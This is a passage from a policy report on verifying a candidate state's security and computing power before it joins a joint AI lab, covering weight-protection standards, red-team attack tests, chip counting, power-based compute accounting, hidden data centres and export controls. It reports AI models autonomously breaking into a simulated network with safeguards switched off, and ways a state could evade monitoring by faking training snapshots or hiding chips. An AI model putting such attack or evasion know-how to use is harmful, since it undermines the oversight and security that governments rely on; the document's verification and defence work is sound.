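Physical measures are the easiest to verify because reviewers are checking for something that is present. The SL5 Standard calls for shielded racks that weaken escaping signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. An engineer can test this by placing a transmitter of known strength inside and measuring the signal at points around the outside. Another member's engineer can repeat the test a month later with different equipment. The rules on which the standard draws require guards to respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if secret material is in the open and within 15 if it is locked away, and reviewers can time the response. Walls also change slowly, so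 a measurement is probably still valid three months later.

Copies of the weights are hard to count. A training run saves snapshots at intervals, engineers make backups, and someone may have copied a version to another machine to test a repair. RAND lists extra, less secure copies as a separate attack vector. Reviewers can search the candidate's storage for files of the right size, but they can't check everywhere a portable drive might be kept.

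Hardware attestation lets a reviewer verify that a chip is genuine and learn which firmware (the built-in software that controls it) it is running, even if the candidate controls everything around the chip. The maker puts a secret key into the chip during manufacture. When the chip starts up, it records which firmware it has loaded and signs this record with the key. The reviewer then checks the signature.

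Thiergart and colleagues point out several gaps in today's products. Nvidia's Blackwell chips are not fully independent of the host computer, because they depend on a protected area in its main processor to isolate their memory and check their code. Manufacturers don't promise protection against physical attacks, and here the candidate owns the building and has as much time as it wants. Current chips also can't prevent an attacker from combining individually permitted operations into a sequence that carries data out.

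Testing can verify only part of the security of the supply chain. The SL5 Standard asks buyers to test a sample of new AI chips to confirm that they refuse unsigned firmware and block the host from protected memory, and to examine critical parts with X-rays and electrical tests. These checks are good at exposing counterfeits and crude alterations, but they are of little use against a deliberate backdoor, because its designer knows which tests to expect. For example, a chip could behave normally until it receives one particular 128-bit sequence, then reveal its keys. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 such sequences, so a tester trying a billion every second would need about 10^22 years to try them all. Reading the design might reveal the backdoor sooner, but only if the maker shared the design and the chip matched it.

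A candidate could honestly tell the reviewers that its equipment has no backdoor and still be wrong. RAND's references include a briefing book on Crypto AG, a Swiss firm that American and West German intelligence secretly owned. For decades, the firm sold rigged encryption machines to governments around the world, including allies.

An earlier theft is just as hard to rule out. The only evidence may be traces in logs, which a capable intruder can erase. SL4 therefore requires hardware protection for logs, but that doesn't help with the years before the candidate installed it. According to RAND, most intrusions by the most advanced attackers go undiscovered for years, and national security experts told its researchers that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A candidate's report that it has found no sign of theft therefore gives the members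 only weak evidence that none occurred.

The members' main concern is an intruder who still has access when the lab's weights arrive. An earlier theft of the candidate's own models was the candidate's loss. New machines in a new enclave would remove much of the members' concern, because the intruder would have to break in again, but they would not stop a bribed employee who moved there with the rest of the staff.

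### How an attack test works

An attack test, also called red-teaming, is an authorised attempt by specialists to break into a system. It examines many security measures at once and, unlike a checklist, can show how they fail together. RAND's requirements for testing rise with the security level. At SL2, outsiders must review the security. SL3 requires an elite external team with substantial funding, access to the design and code, and permission to act as a malicious employee. At SL4, the testers must have experience with intelligence agencies, and staff must regularly try to extract the weights, both by hand and with automated tools. SL5 adds a search for zero-days, which are flaws that neither the manufacturer nor the wider security community has found.

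The two sides first agree on the scope of the test. Breaking into a computer without permission is a crime in most countries, so the testers need written authority from the government and from any private owner of the data centre. They also need a target they can steal without causing harm. The candidate could provide a file of random numbers, as large as real weights and under the same protection, and the testers would succeed if they got that file out. The agreement should also list the systems that the testers must leave alone and name someone who can stop the test at any hour.

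The result of a security test depends heavily on the access testers start with. Testers who begin on the public internet may spend all their time trying to get in, while a real intelligence agency could have bought or stolen access years ago. The review should therefore include tests that start from outside with no access, from inside with an ordinary employee's account, and from inside with an administrator's account or the design documents. For SL3 and above, RAND advises assuming that attackers already have some access or ability that nobody expected.

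The test's main weakness is its short duration. Five specialists working for six weeks put in 30 person-weeks, while the attacker described in the SL5 Standard, with 1,000 people over two years, would put in more than 100,000, over 3,000 times as much. Hiring a few more testers can't close that gap, but generous starting access makes up for some of it by giving testers what a real attacker would have spent those years obtaining. Only a handful of the candidate's officials should know the dates, because the test can't show whether the security team would have noticed an attack if the team is expecting one.

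The candidate needs every detail of the testers' findings, and needs it immediately if they discover a vulnerability that others could already be exploiting. The members need to know which targets the testers reached, from which starting point, how long it took and whether anyone noticed. They do not need instructions for repeating the attack, which would be dangerous in the hands of a dozen governments. After the candidate repairs the faults, the testers try again.

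### What a failed attack proves

One success is enough to disprove the claim that a system can stop attackers of that strength. Failures prove much less. The arithmetic is the same as for a random sample of chips, with *p* as each independent attack's chance of success. After ten failures, the highest rate of success that one cannot rule out at 95% confidence is the rate at which ten failures would happen one time in twenty:

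(1 − *p*)^10 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

If ten expert teams all fail to break in, the true success rate might still be as high as 26% per attempt, at 95% confidence. Thirty failures lower that upper limit to about 10%, and 59 lower it to 5%. Even 5% is not very reassuring if the weights are valuable, because an attacker who tries twenty times at that rate has a 64% chance of getting in.

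The calculation also overstates the candidate's security. Ten attempts by one team are not independent, and the limit applies only to attackers about as good as the testers. After any major repair, the earlier failed attempts are weaker evidence because they tested an earlier version of the system.

Reviewers can learn more from the same number of tests by attacking each layer of security separately. If forty attacks on a whole system all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 7%. Suppose instead that testers attack each of four layers ten times, each time assuming that the other three have already been breached. If every attack fails, the success rate against each layer could still be as high as 26%. If no layer is worse than that and the layers fail independently, an attacker would get through all four less than 0.5% of the time (0.26^4). A single administrator with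 passwords for all four layers would undermine that independence, so reviewers should check for such a person first.

### Whether a state would allow it

Many governments would refuse to let foreigners attack their systems. The testers might learn how the state protects its other secrets. Some of them would probably have worked for a foreign intelligence service, since that is where people acquire the experience RAND asks for at SL4. The tests could also accidentally shut down something the public depends on.

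To test the security of its model weights, the candidate could choose a private company from a list that the members approve, or use its own specialists while the reviewers watch. A government would most easily accept domestic specialists, but they have an obvious reason not to try too hard. The reviewers could reduce this problem by planting faults that only they and one or two officials know about, and counting how many the specialists find. If the specialists find only two out of ten, their failure to get at the weights is weak evidence that the weights are secure.

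The candidate could also build a replica of the protected network, with the same equipment, software and settings but no secrets, for foreign specialists to attack. A successful attack would usually mean that the real site has the same fault. A failed attack would be weaker evidence of security than a failed attack on the real site, because a replica lacks the forgotten accounts, temporary exceptions and tired employees of a real network. The reviewers would also have to confirm that the two networks match, for instance by picking machines at random in the real building and comparing cryptographic fingerprints of their settings with those in the replica. Replicas also take time to build. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) needed five months to design, build and secure a simulated company network that was smaller than most real ones.

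If the candidate plans a new site for the lab's weights, the best time for testers to attack it is after the equipment is installed and before the weights arrive. They can then test the real building and network while there are no weights to steal. A government could agree to this far more easily than to a test attack on its defence ministry. The test wouldn't measure the ministry's security, but the members don't intend to keep their weights there.

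### How a rating ages

Security levels are defined relative to attackers, whose capabilities improve over time. RAND's scores describe what was feasible in 2024, and RAND expected some of them to change substantially. AI has sped up attackers' improvement so much that a rating could be out of date before the members vote.

The clearest evidence is a test on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network had stronger security controls than an earlier one and no deliberately planted way in. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed its design. Two OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every run they completed. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for its predecessor,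 GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's best run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Some conditions favoured the models. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), nobody was monitoring the network or responding to the attack. A setup mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no passwords, so in effect they started with a foothold inside. Other conditions made the task harder, or at least different. The models had no internet access, and a small network without cloud services or real users offers fewer ways in. AISI regards the result as a lower bound on what the models can do. It does not show that they could steal from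 a guarded SL4 site. But an SL3 site is supposed to withstand an attacker who already has a foothold, as the models in effect did, and their attack cost about as much as a hotel room.

The model that failed should worry reviewers most, because a stronger attacker replaced it within months. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, did not solve Zero Energy in any attempt, although AISI allows that it might have done so with more time or different instructions. If a candidate had owned this network and reviewers had attacked it in August with the strongest model then on sale, every attack would have failed, even if they had run hundreds. By mid-November, a newer model would have broken into the same unchanged network every time. Statistics from failed attacks apply only to the attacker tested.

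Other measurements also show that models are getting better at hacking. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish an easier simulated attack of 32 steps, though in only 3 of 10 attempts. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models on real software and hardware, reports that the success rate on its hard challenges rose from 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with GPT-6 Astra. Neither model solved any of its elite challenges, so the best human attackers probably still have an edge. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February estimate that the length of hacking tasks models could complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace it would grow almost sixfold in a year, and newer models have since exceeded the estimate.

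Safeguards and restricted access keep the strongest models from most attackers for a while. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of their safeguards, trailed closed models in hacking by four to seven months. If that lag held, anyone could have a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027. AISI warns that its figure for the lag does not predict whether open models will reproduce the most recent jumps. Even so, a candidate whose review ends in January should plan for criminals to have, by summer, capabilities that only a few laboratories have now.

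Some security measures will become outdated faster than others. Shielding that lets out one ten-billionth of a signal will still do so regardless of the attacker's software. A hardware limit on outgoing data also holds up well, as long as the weights stay large. Defences that depend on attackers not finding flaws in complicated software become outdated fastest, and are also the hardest for reviewers to check. Defenders can use the same AI models as attackers to find the flaws first, which gives an advantage to candidates that repair quickly. A useful rating would therefore include its date, the strongest attacker used in testing and how long the candidate took to fix the flaws found. Members could ask for a new attack test whenever a much stronger model appears, instead of once every few years.

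### Ideas that people carry in their heads

A joint AI lab's researchers will know better ways to train models, and that knowledge is worth stealing as well as the weights. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the RAND report, between 2012 and 2023 such improvements halved the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a state that obtained two years' worth of these ideas could train a comparable model with about an eighth of the computing power.

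Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out 44 attack vectors for algorithmic insights, their term for a lab's methods, and five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) aimed at the same classes of attacker as the security levels for weights. Protecting insights requires suitable protection for the weights, partly because a thief can learn some of the methods from them, as well as further measures. A lab may still choose different levels for the two, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights, if it thinks attackers are more interested in the weights.

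Training insights differ from model weights mainly in size. A line so slow that it would take 93 days to send a terabyte of weights could send a two-page description of a training method in about a twentieth of a second. A researcher can also remember the method. Insights exist in code, documents, chat messages and conversations, so there is no single store to lock up. The specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought it was highly feasible for attackers of every class, including amateurs, to get insights from people, for example through a careless remark at a conference or a friendly approach by someone posing as a colleague.

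The main defence is compartmentalisation, so each person learns only what their work requires. At ISL3, a lab formally classifies its information, divides its networks and runs an insider-threat programme. ISL4 and ISL5 may involve isolated facilities, vetting to government standards, and restrictions on whom researchers may talk to and where they may travel. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these levels to reduce productivity more than the same levels for weights, because they interfere with the ordinary conversations through which scientists do much of their research.

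Reviewers can check some of the protections around a lab's research methods. They can log in as a researcher on one team and try to open another team's documents, or compare the list of people who know a method with the list of people who need it. They could also have a stranger call ten employees with a plausible story and count how many answer questions about their work. But reviewers can't check what scientists say in private conversations. If a rival lab starts using the same method a year later, nobody may be able to tell whether it stole the idea or came up with it independently.

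## Data centres and computing power, declared and hidden

The candidate declares its data centres and claims to have no others. A member with undeclared chips could use them to run a copied model or train a rival to the lab's model without the other members knowing. It would make sense for reviewers to start with the declared sites, where they can count the chips in person.

### Counting chips at a declared site

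The candidate would first hand over a register of its sites, giving each site's address, owner, operator and power connection size, and the model and serial number of every AI chip. Reviewers should ask to see a random sample of the registered chips, to expose entries for chips that don't exist. They should also pick racks at random and look up their chips in the register, to expose chips that were left off. Auditors check warehouse stock in both directions for the same reason.

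A candidate with two sites could show the same chips twice by driving them between the sites overnight. Reviewers can prevent this by counting both sites on the same day or by putting numbered seals on the racks. A hidden room is harder to deal with because reviewers count only the chips in the halls they enter. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from the IAEA, whose inspectors compare nuclear facilities with their plans, partly through visits during construction. A candidate still building its data centre could invite reviewers before the walls are closed.

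Reviewers could corroborate the count with records from the chip maker, the company that assembled the servers, or the exporting country's customs service. The candidate's own invoices add little, since an official who falsified the register could also falsify them. Electricity bills have the same problem wherever the state owns the power company. Reviewers can avoid it by putting their own meter on the cables that enter the site.

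### What the power supply reveals

The electricity a site uses gives a rough check on the number of chips inside it:

chips = site power ÷ (power per chip × cooling overhead)

A site with 20,000 H100 chips should draw about 34 megawatts at full load, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip and a cooling overhead of 1.2. The power per chip includes the chip's share of the rest of the server. The cooling overhead is the site's total power divided by the power that reaches the computers, so 1.2 means that cooling and other losses add 20%.

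Suppose the reviewers' meter shows 45 megawatts. The formula then gives about 26,800 chips, which suggests that 6,800 are hidden. But if the cooling is poor and the overhead is really 1.6, the same 45 megawatts corresponds to about 20,100 chips, close to the declared 20,000. Reviewers would have to meter the cooling separately to find out which is right. A low reading is also ambiguous, because idle chips use less power than busy ones.

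How much a discrepancy matters depends on how much computing the missing chips could do:

operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

An operation here is one addition or multiplication, and utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second at the precision commonly used for training. Now take a much larger site with a supply of one gigawatt, or a million kilowatts. Australia and France both plan projects on that scale, according to Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment. The number of H100s it could hold is

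1,000,000 ÷ (1.4 × 1.2) ≈ 595,000

If the reviewers' figures are off by 5%, they could miss about 30,000 chips. At 40% utilisation, in a month of 2.6 million seconds, those chips could do

30,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10^6 ≈ 3 × 10^25 operations

The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and puts extra duties on its developer. To rule out a training run of that size in a single month, the reviewers would have to account for all but about 9,600 (1.6%) of the chips. An error of 5% could hide a run three times as large. Power readings are far less precise than the 1.6% required, as the cooling example showed.

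Koopmanschap and Barten list four treaty proposals that would ban training runs above a fixed size, with limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The 30,000 missing chips would reach the lowest limit in less than a day and the highest in a little over two and a half years. Members therefore need to agree on how much undeclared computing would worry them before reviewers can say whether their measurements are good enough. The error is also smaller at smaller sites. At the data centre with 20,000 chips, 5% is 1,000 chips, which would need more than nine months to do 10^25 operations.

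The same percentage error is more serious with newer chips, because reviewers would lose track of nearly twice as much computing, even though fewer chips would be missing. By December 2025, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips on more than 200 megawatts. A one-gigawatt site could hold about 417,000 of them, so a 5% error would be about 21,000 chips. Each chip has a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second, and in a month the missing chips could do about 5.4 × 10^25 operations.

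A steady electricity bill doesn't show that a site's computing power is steady, because newer chips can do more computing per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one of Google's data centres in Nebraska has the computing power of 199,000 H100s on 237 megawatts. It projects the equivalent of 904,000 H100s on 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028, which is 2.7 times as much computing per megawatt. A candidate that quietly replaced its old chips with new ones could more than double its computing power without using any more electricity. Reviewers therefore need to check the model of each chip as well as how many chips there are.

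### Accounting for the work

Even with a perfect count of the chips, reviewers wouldn't know what the chips had been used for. They can try to establish this through compute accounting, which means checking that the declared uses of a data centre add up to all the computing it could have done. Scher and Thiergart describe it as a kind of bookkeeping in which the site records what its chips did, reviewers verify the entries, and the candidate shows that too few chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) are left over for a large undeclared run.

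Baker and colleagues set out several ways to do the sum with meters and other sensors. The simplest is to measure how long the chips were active and compare this with the time an efficient operator would have needed for the declared work:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × best achievable utilisation)

Suppose the 20,000 chips ran for 30 days, or 14.4 million chip-hours, and the candidate declares one training run of 1.8 × 10^25 operations. An H100 can do at most 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour. If the best achievable utilisation is 45%, the run should have taken 11.1 million chip-hours, which leaves 3.3 million unexplained, or 23% of the month. The meter readings would be the same whether the candidate used that time for secret work or its engineers reached only 35% utilisation, in which case the declared run took up almost the whole month.

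Baker and colleagues estimate that utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the programmers' skill. They suggest that the verifier could help an honest but inefficient operator reach the assumed level. In a pre-admission review, this would mean helping a state get more out of its chips before the members had decided whether to trust it.

Reviewers could instead estimate the number of operations from the power the chips drew, but the relationship between the two varies with the type of calculation, the temperature, the clock speed and even the wear on the hardware. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, the speed of the whole cluster varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day. Chips also often repeat a calculation because that is quicker than fetching the stored result, so some of the electricity goes into operations that don't count towards the declared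 total.

A more detailed method compares power use over time with the pattern that the declared work should produce. Training and answering users' questions produce different patterns. But a cheater might be able to do the declared work in fewer chip-hours while keeping the pattern the same, and Baker and colleagues treat how hard this would be as an open question.

All of these methods depend on where the meters are. A few ordinary meters can cover a whole building, but the reviewers then have to subtract the power used by everything except the AI chips. Measuring each chip separately is more accurate but may require an extra component inside every server. Either way, someone has to look for unmetered cables and backup generators.

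Network taps could help detect an undeclared training run. When thousands of chips train one model, they constantly exchange updates, so an undeclared run would add traffic that the declared work does not explain. Taps placed further from the chips are easier to fit but miss more of this traffic. Taps are also useless if the candidate encrypts the traffic and keeps the key. Members would want that encryption at any site that held their weights, so the candidate would have to share the key with the monitoring device and nobody else.

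Partial re-running tests whether the declared work took place. During training, the candidate saves a snapshot of the model at regular intervals, along with the code and data it used. Reviewers pick some intervals at random, load the snapshot from the start of each, run the declared code on the declared data, and check whether this produces the next snapshot. If a run has 10,000 intervals and the candidate invented 5% of them, re-running 59 gives a 95% chance of catching at least one invented interval. That takes about 0.6% of the original computing. For a month's work on 20,000 chips, it would take 128 similar chips about four weeks, if so small a cluster can run the intervals at all.

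A re-run may not match the original exactly, because computers round off numbers as they go, and chips that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different totals. Reviewers would have to accept a near match, which makes cheating easier. Baker and colleagues warn that a candidate might be able to fake snapshots that pass the test, and that researchers still have to develop checks for code and data designed to do this.

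The two sides also need a computer they both trust. The candidate will worry that the reviewers' machines could copy its model, and the reviewers will worry that the candidate's machines could be rigged. Baker and colleagues propose a room within a room. The reviewers would supply and guard the machines in the inner room, while the candidate would control the outer room, block signals and search people as they leave. States would still have to build these computing clusters, but the clusters could be small.

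Some declared work, such as weather forecasting, will have nothing to do with AI, and a method designed to check AI training by re-running it won't work on a weather model. Baker and colleagues suggest moving such work to other kinds of chip or devising a separate check for it. They also suggest asking whether the declared use makes sense for the organisation. For example, a national weather service could plausibly use 500 AI chips, but it would need to explain why it had 15,000.

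### What could be in place before admission

Without needing new chips, reviewers could have the register, random counts, seals, cameras and ordinary electricity meters working within a normal review, and could also try re-running a small sample of the candidate's work if both sides managed to set up a trusted room in time.

The more ambitious devices are still at the pilot stage. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) describes the hardware engineering firm's pilot, which combines network taps with re-running on a single rack of Nvidia H200s. Amodo is also working on power analysis and ways to prove that a chip's memory has been wiped. The same article describes a testbed at the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team attacks monitoring equipment attached to racks of H100 servers. That team controls the test plan and publishes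 the results, including failures. Its findings should be more useful to reviewers than the developers' own descriptions, since both companies have an interest in the technology's success. But a device that withstands tests on a few racks may still be difficult to fit and maintain across 20,000 chips.

A cruder measure, limiting how much data can flow in and out of a group of chips, might be ready sooner. Scher and Thiergart consider it promising. For example, 128 chips could exchange data freely among themselves but have only a slow connection to the rest of the site. They could still answer users' questions in text, which takes little data, but they could not efficiently join other groups to train a large model. On their own, 128 H100s would need about six years to do 10^25 operations. Scher and Thiergart think this would require only minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access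 and monitoring, and the reviewers would not have to see any code. A candidate that says a site only runs finished models could accept such limits there to support that claim.

Monitoring equipment also cannot show what a site did before the equipment was installed. For that earlier period, the reviewers have only the candidate's records, any bills from an independent power company, and whatever snapshots the candidate saved. By the time of the vote, they would probably have observed the number of chips at each declared site, corroborated it with sales records, and tested a small part of the declared work. The members would have to rely on the candidate's account of most past use.

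### Foreign operators

A government can promise access to a data centre only if it can make the operator cooperate, and the operator is often a foreign company. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, catalogued 775 data-centre projects outside the United States to find out which countries' companies run them. They searched 193 countries with an AI search tool, used ordinary searches and industry databases where it gave no clear result, and reviewed every entry by hand. The search ended in the third quarter of 2024 and found existing and planned projects in 123 countries, with a total recorded value of $360 billion. Few operators publish how many chips they have, so the study uses the money invested as a proxy for computing power.

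| Nationality of operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese (including sites in China) | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Same as the host country (other than China) | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than a fifth of the projects but almost half by value, because they run the larger ones. The figures are rough. Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 36% of the investment, partly because planned sites often haven't announced one, so the domestic share could be well above 11%. The study also relies on public reports, which are scarce for China and for sensitive projects anywhere. Even so, a review that assumed the candidate's government controlled every data centre on its territory would often be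 wrong.

The host country has legal authority over what happens on its soil. It can require operators to register their chips, keep records and let inspectors in, and a candidate could pass such a law before applying for admission. But it cannot promise that a foreign operator will disobey the operator's home government. Richardson and colleagues point out that both the United States and China have laws that compel their companies to comply with government requests for data, wherever the data is stored. Two or three governments may therefore have a legal claim on the same data centre. Which one prevails depends on their power to enforce their claims, the company, and any agreements between the states.

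How much this matters to the members depends on the operator's home country. If that country is already a member, its government could join the candidate and the operator in a written agreement on inspections. If it is a non-member that the members distrust, the simplest solution is for the candidate to promise that the lab's weights will never enter the building. Reviewers could check that promise with the same methods they would use for any other copy of the weights.

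A foreign operator can also make the review easier. Operators normally bill customers by the chip-hour, so their accounts record who used how much and when. If the candidate doesn't control the operator, reviewers can use those accounts as an independent check on its declaration. Outsiders have few other ways to learn who the customers are. Epoch AI acknowledges in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it. If the operator owes its customers confidentiality, reviewers could ask for total usage by each type of customer and the names of only the largest customers.

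### Searching from outside

Large AI data centres are hard to disguise because they must shed so much heat. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how researchers recognise them in satellite images by their cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. Where the images are inconclusive, permits and other documents often provide a more precise address. Older images then show when builders cleared the land and finished the roofs.

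The visible signs become less distinctive as the site gets smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten describe sites of three sizes, measured in H100-equivalents. A site with 10,000 fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs large chillers or an array of cooling towers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so an array next to such a small building is suspicious. A site with 1,000 can use the kind of air-cooled chiller found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits into a 12-metre container whose cooling units look like ordinary air conditioning.

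Infrared images can show whether a building is giving off heat. The satellite company SatVu says its images show details down to 3.5 metres by day and night, and that a future group of satellites could pass over a site up to 20 times a day, DataCentreNews UK reports. SatVu also plans to monitor steelworks and cement kilns this way, so a hot building could be a data centre or a factory, and a reviewer would need other evidence to tell which. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) note in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that a state could also put a data centre underground or pump its heat into a large body of water to hide it.

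Electricity records are similarly poor at revealing small data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate from *Compute at Scale* (2023) that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough for investigators to check one by one. But a site with 100 H100-equivalents uses about as much power as a mid-sized business, of which there are millions. A site with its own generators may hardly appear in the grid's records. Wasil and colleagues mention the possibility of hiding a data centre inside a power plant, where heavy cables and cooling towers would not look unusual.

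The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates of how small a site each method could find, in H100-equivalents.

| Method | If nobody tries to hide the site | If the state hides it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, including infrared | 10,000 | Partly effective at 100,000 |
| Survey from aircraft | 10,000; partly effective at 1,000 | Partly effective at 100,000 |
| Electricity records | 100,000; partly effective at 1,000 | Partly effective at 100,000 |
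| Documents, sales records and human sources | 10,000; partly effective at 100 | Hard to estimate from public information |

The figure of 10,000 for satellites rests on a single open-source analysis. Public researchers often do worse, because they also have to know where to look. Epoch AI told 404 Media's readers that it may miss obscure sites, and that the many data centres below 100 megawatts could together hold significant computing power. Reviewers would have an advantage if the candidate gave them its electricity records and permission to fly over its territory. They could then compare several kinds of evidence for the same building.

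Hidden sites are the greater problem. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a hidden site of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. Satellites might just miss a site with 10,000 H100s, which at 40% utilisation could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in 29 days.

A state could also divide the chips among several smaller buildings. Ten sites with 2,000 chips each would be much less conspicuous than one with 20,000. Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training, in which separate data centres work on one model, to make dividing the chips easier. This is one of their main reasons for preferring to track the chips.

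### Balancing deliveries against chips found

A limit on the number of missing chips is also a limit on hidden computing power, and reviewers can work it out without finding any buildings:

unaccounted for = delivered − found − known to have left or been scrapped

Reviewers can compare the number of chips delivered, taken from the chip maker's sales records and the exporting countries' customs data, with the number counted at the declared sites. If 21,000 chips were delivered and 20,000 are found, the candidate has to explain the other 1,000. Suppose its papers show that 400 broke down and went back to the maker, and the maker confirms it. The remaining 600 would need about 16 months to do 10^25 operations. Satellites would not find a site with 600 chips, but the comparison shows that a hidden site stocked from these deliveries could not hold more than that.

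A state can't easily make its own advanced AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the world's advanced logic chips, and only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. A factory for frontier AI chips is too large and complex for anyone to build in secret today. So the chips in a hidden data centre must have come from a known manufacturer, and there is probably a record of the original sale.

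The balance is most useful for candidates with few chips. A 3% error in the delivery figures is about 600 chips for a country that has received 20,000, but 30,000 chips for one that has received a million. Many possible members are at the lower end. Phillips-Robins and colleagues name Australia, Italy and South Korea among the American allies with no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation. An unexplained shipment of several thousand chips would stand out in a country like that. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million chips worldwide have no known owner, which is far too many for the global figure to be a reassuring limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

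Reviewers should not assume that delivery records cover all the computing power a candidate can use. A server may be assembled in one country, sold to a dealer in a second and installed in a third, and the maker's records may show only the first buyer. Smuggled chips don't appear in the candidate's recorded deliveries, so the balance can be zero even when a hidden site is full of them. A government can also rent computing power abroad, using chips that never cross its border. Older AI chips and consumer graphics cards may not be in the register, though it would take a great many of them to train a frontier model.

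### People who would know

A hidden data centre needs builders, electricians, guards, suppliers and someone to pay the bills. Baker and colleagues list these groups alongside the researchers who would use the chips, and any of them could tell the reviewers about it. Hiding a site in an unusual way may involve more people. For example, a state that wanted to build a data centre underwater might have to hire one of the few companies that have done it before.

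Letting people talk without exposing them is difficult, because their government may be watching their phones and computers. Baker and colleagues therefore propose meetings in person, in a building that the verifier secures. The state would regularly send its relevant staff there, and everyone would stay for the same length of time so that a long visit didn't identify an informant. The staff could also read the parts of the declaration about their own work and say whether those parts are true. Someone who has never heard of a secret site might still notice that the register lists half as many chips as they installed.

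Rewards can also help. Wasil and colleagues describe an American programme that pays people who report violations of financial law 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. Three people who reported that the investment bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money shared $83 million after a $415 million settlement. Their government wanted such reports, but an electrician who reveals a secret government data centre may face prison, so the members would have to consider offering asylum as well as money.

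Members' intelligence agencies might already know about a site, or might notice it from intercepted messages or large payments to suppliers. Such evidence is most useful when it reveals something the reviewers can go and look at. An agency's report that it has found nothing is much weaker evidence.

That weakness applies to every method of searching for hidden sites. Reviewers cannot directly observe that a country has no hidden data centre. They can only look in many places, find nothing, and judge how likely it is that they missed a site. For the candidate with 20,000 chips, they might report that they found no undeclared site above 10 megawatts and that no more than 600 of the delivered chips are unaccounted for. Both statements rest on satellites and sales records that the candidate doesn't control, so they count as corroborated. To conclude that there is no hidden data centre, the members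 would also have to believe that the candidate has not smuggled in chips and put them in a building designed to escape notice, and they may have little more than its word for that.

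## Enforcement of chip export controls

A candidate could honestly declare all of its data centres and still have smugglers buying chips on its territory for someone else. The members would therefore want evidence that it can keep AI chips from forbidden buyers and stop forbidden users from renting them over the internet.

### Laws, officials and penalties

American export controls apply to American chips anywhere in the world, so a dealer in Malaysia who resells them to China can break American law without leaving the country. But American officials cannot simply search a Malaysian warehouse. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the think tank CNAS, Grunewald and Fist (2025) counted only six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. These officers work for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the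 US Commerce Department that administers the controls. The members would therefore depend mostly on the candidate's own law and officials.

That law would have to cover exports of AI chips, re-exports of chips made elsewhere, resale within the country, and remote use. Reviewers can read the text in a day, but they may not be able to tell how officials will apply it to unclear cases. The United States has had this problem. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, and four months later it said it would not enforce the rule. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), exporters then asked BIS whether an older licence requirement for companies with Chinese parents still applied. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that it did. Quartz (2026) reports that, in the meantime, Chinese AI companies may have bought high-end chips without a licence through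 subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia.

Reviewers could look for similar gaps by giving the candidate's licensing office a dozen invented applications. One might come from a local subsidiary of a banned company, and another from a two-month-old trading firm that wants 3,000 chips. If the office approves either without asking questions, even a strict law would do little to control exports.

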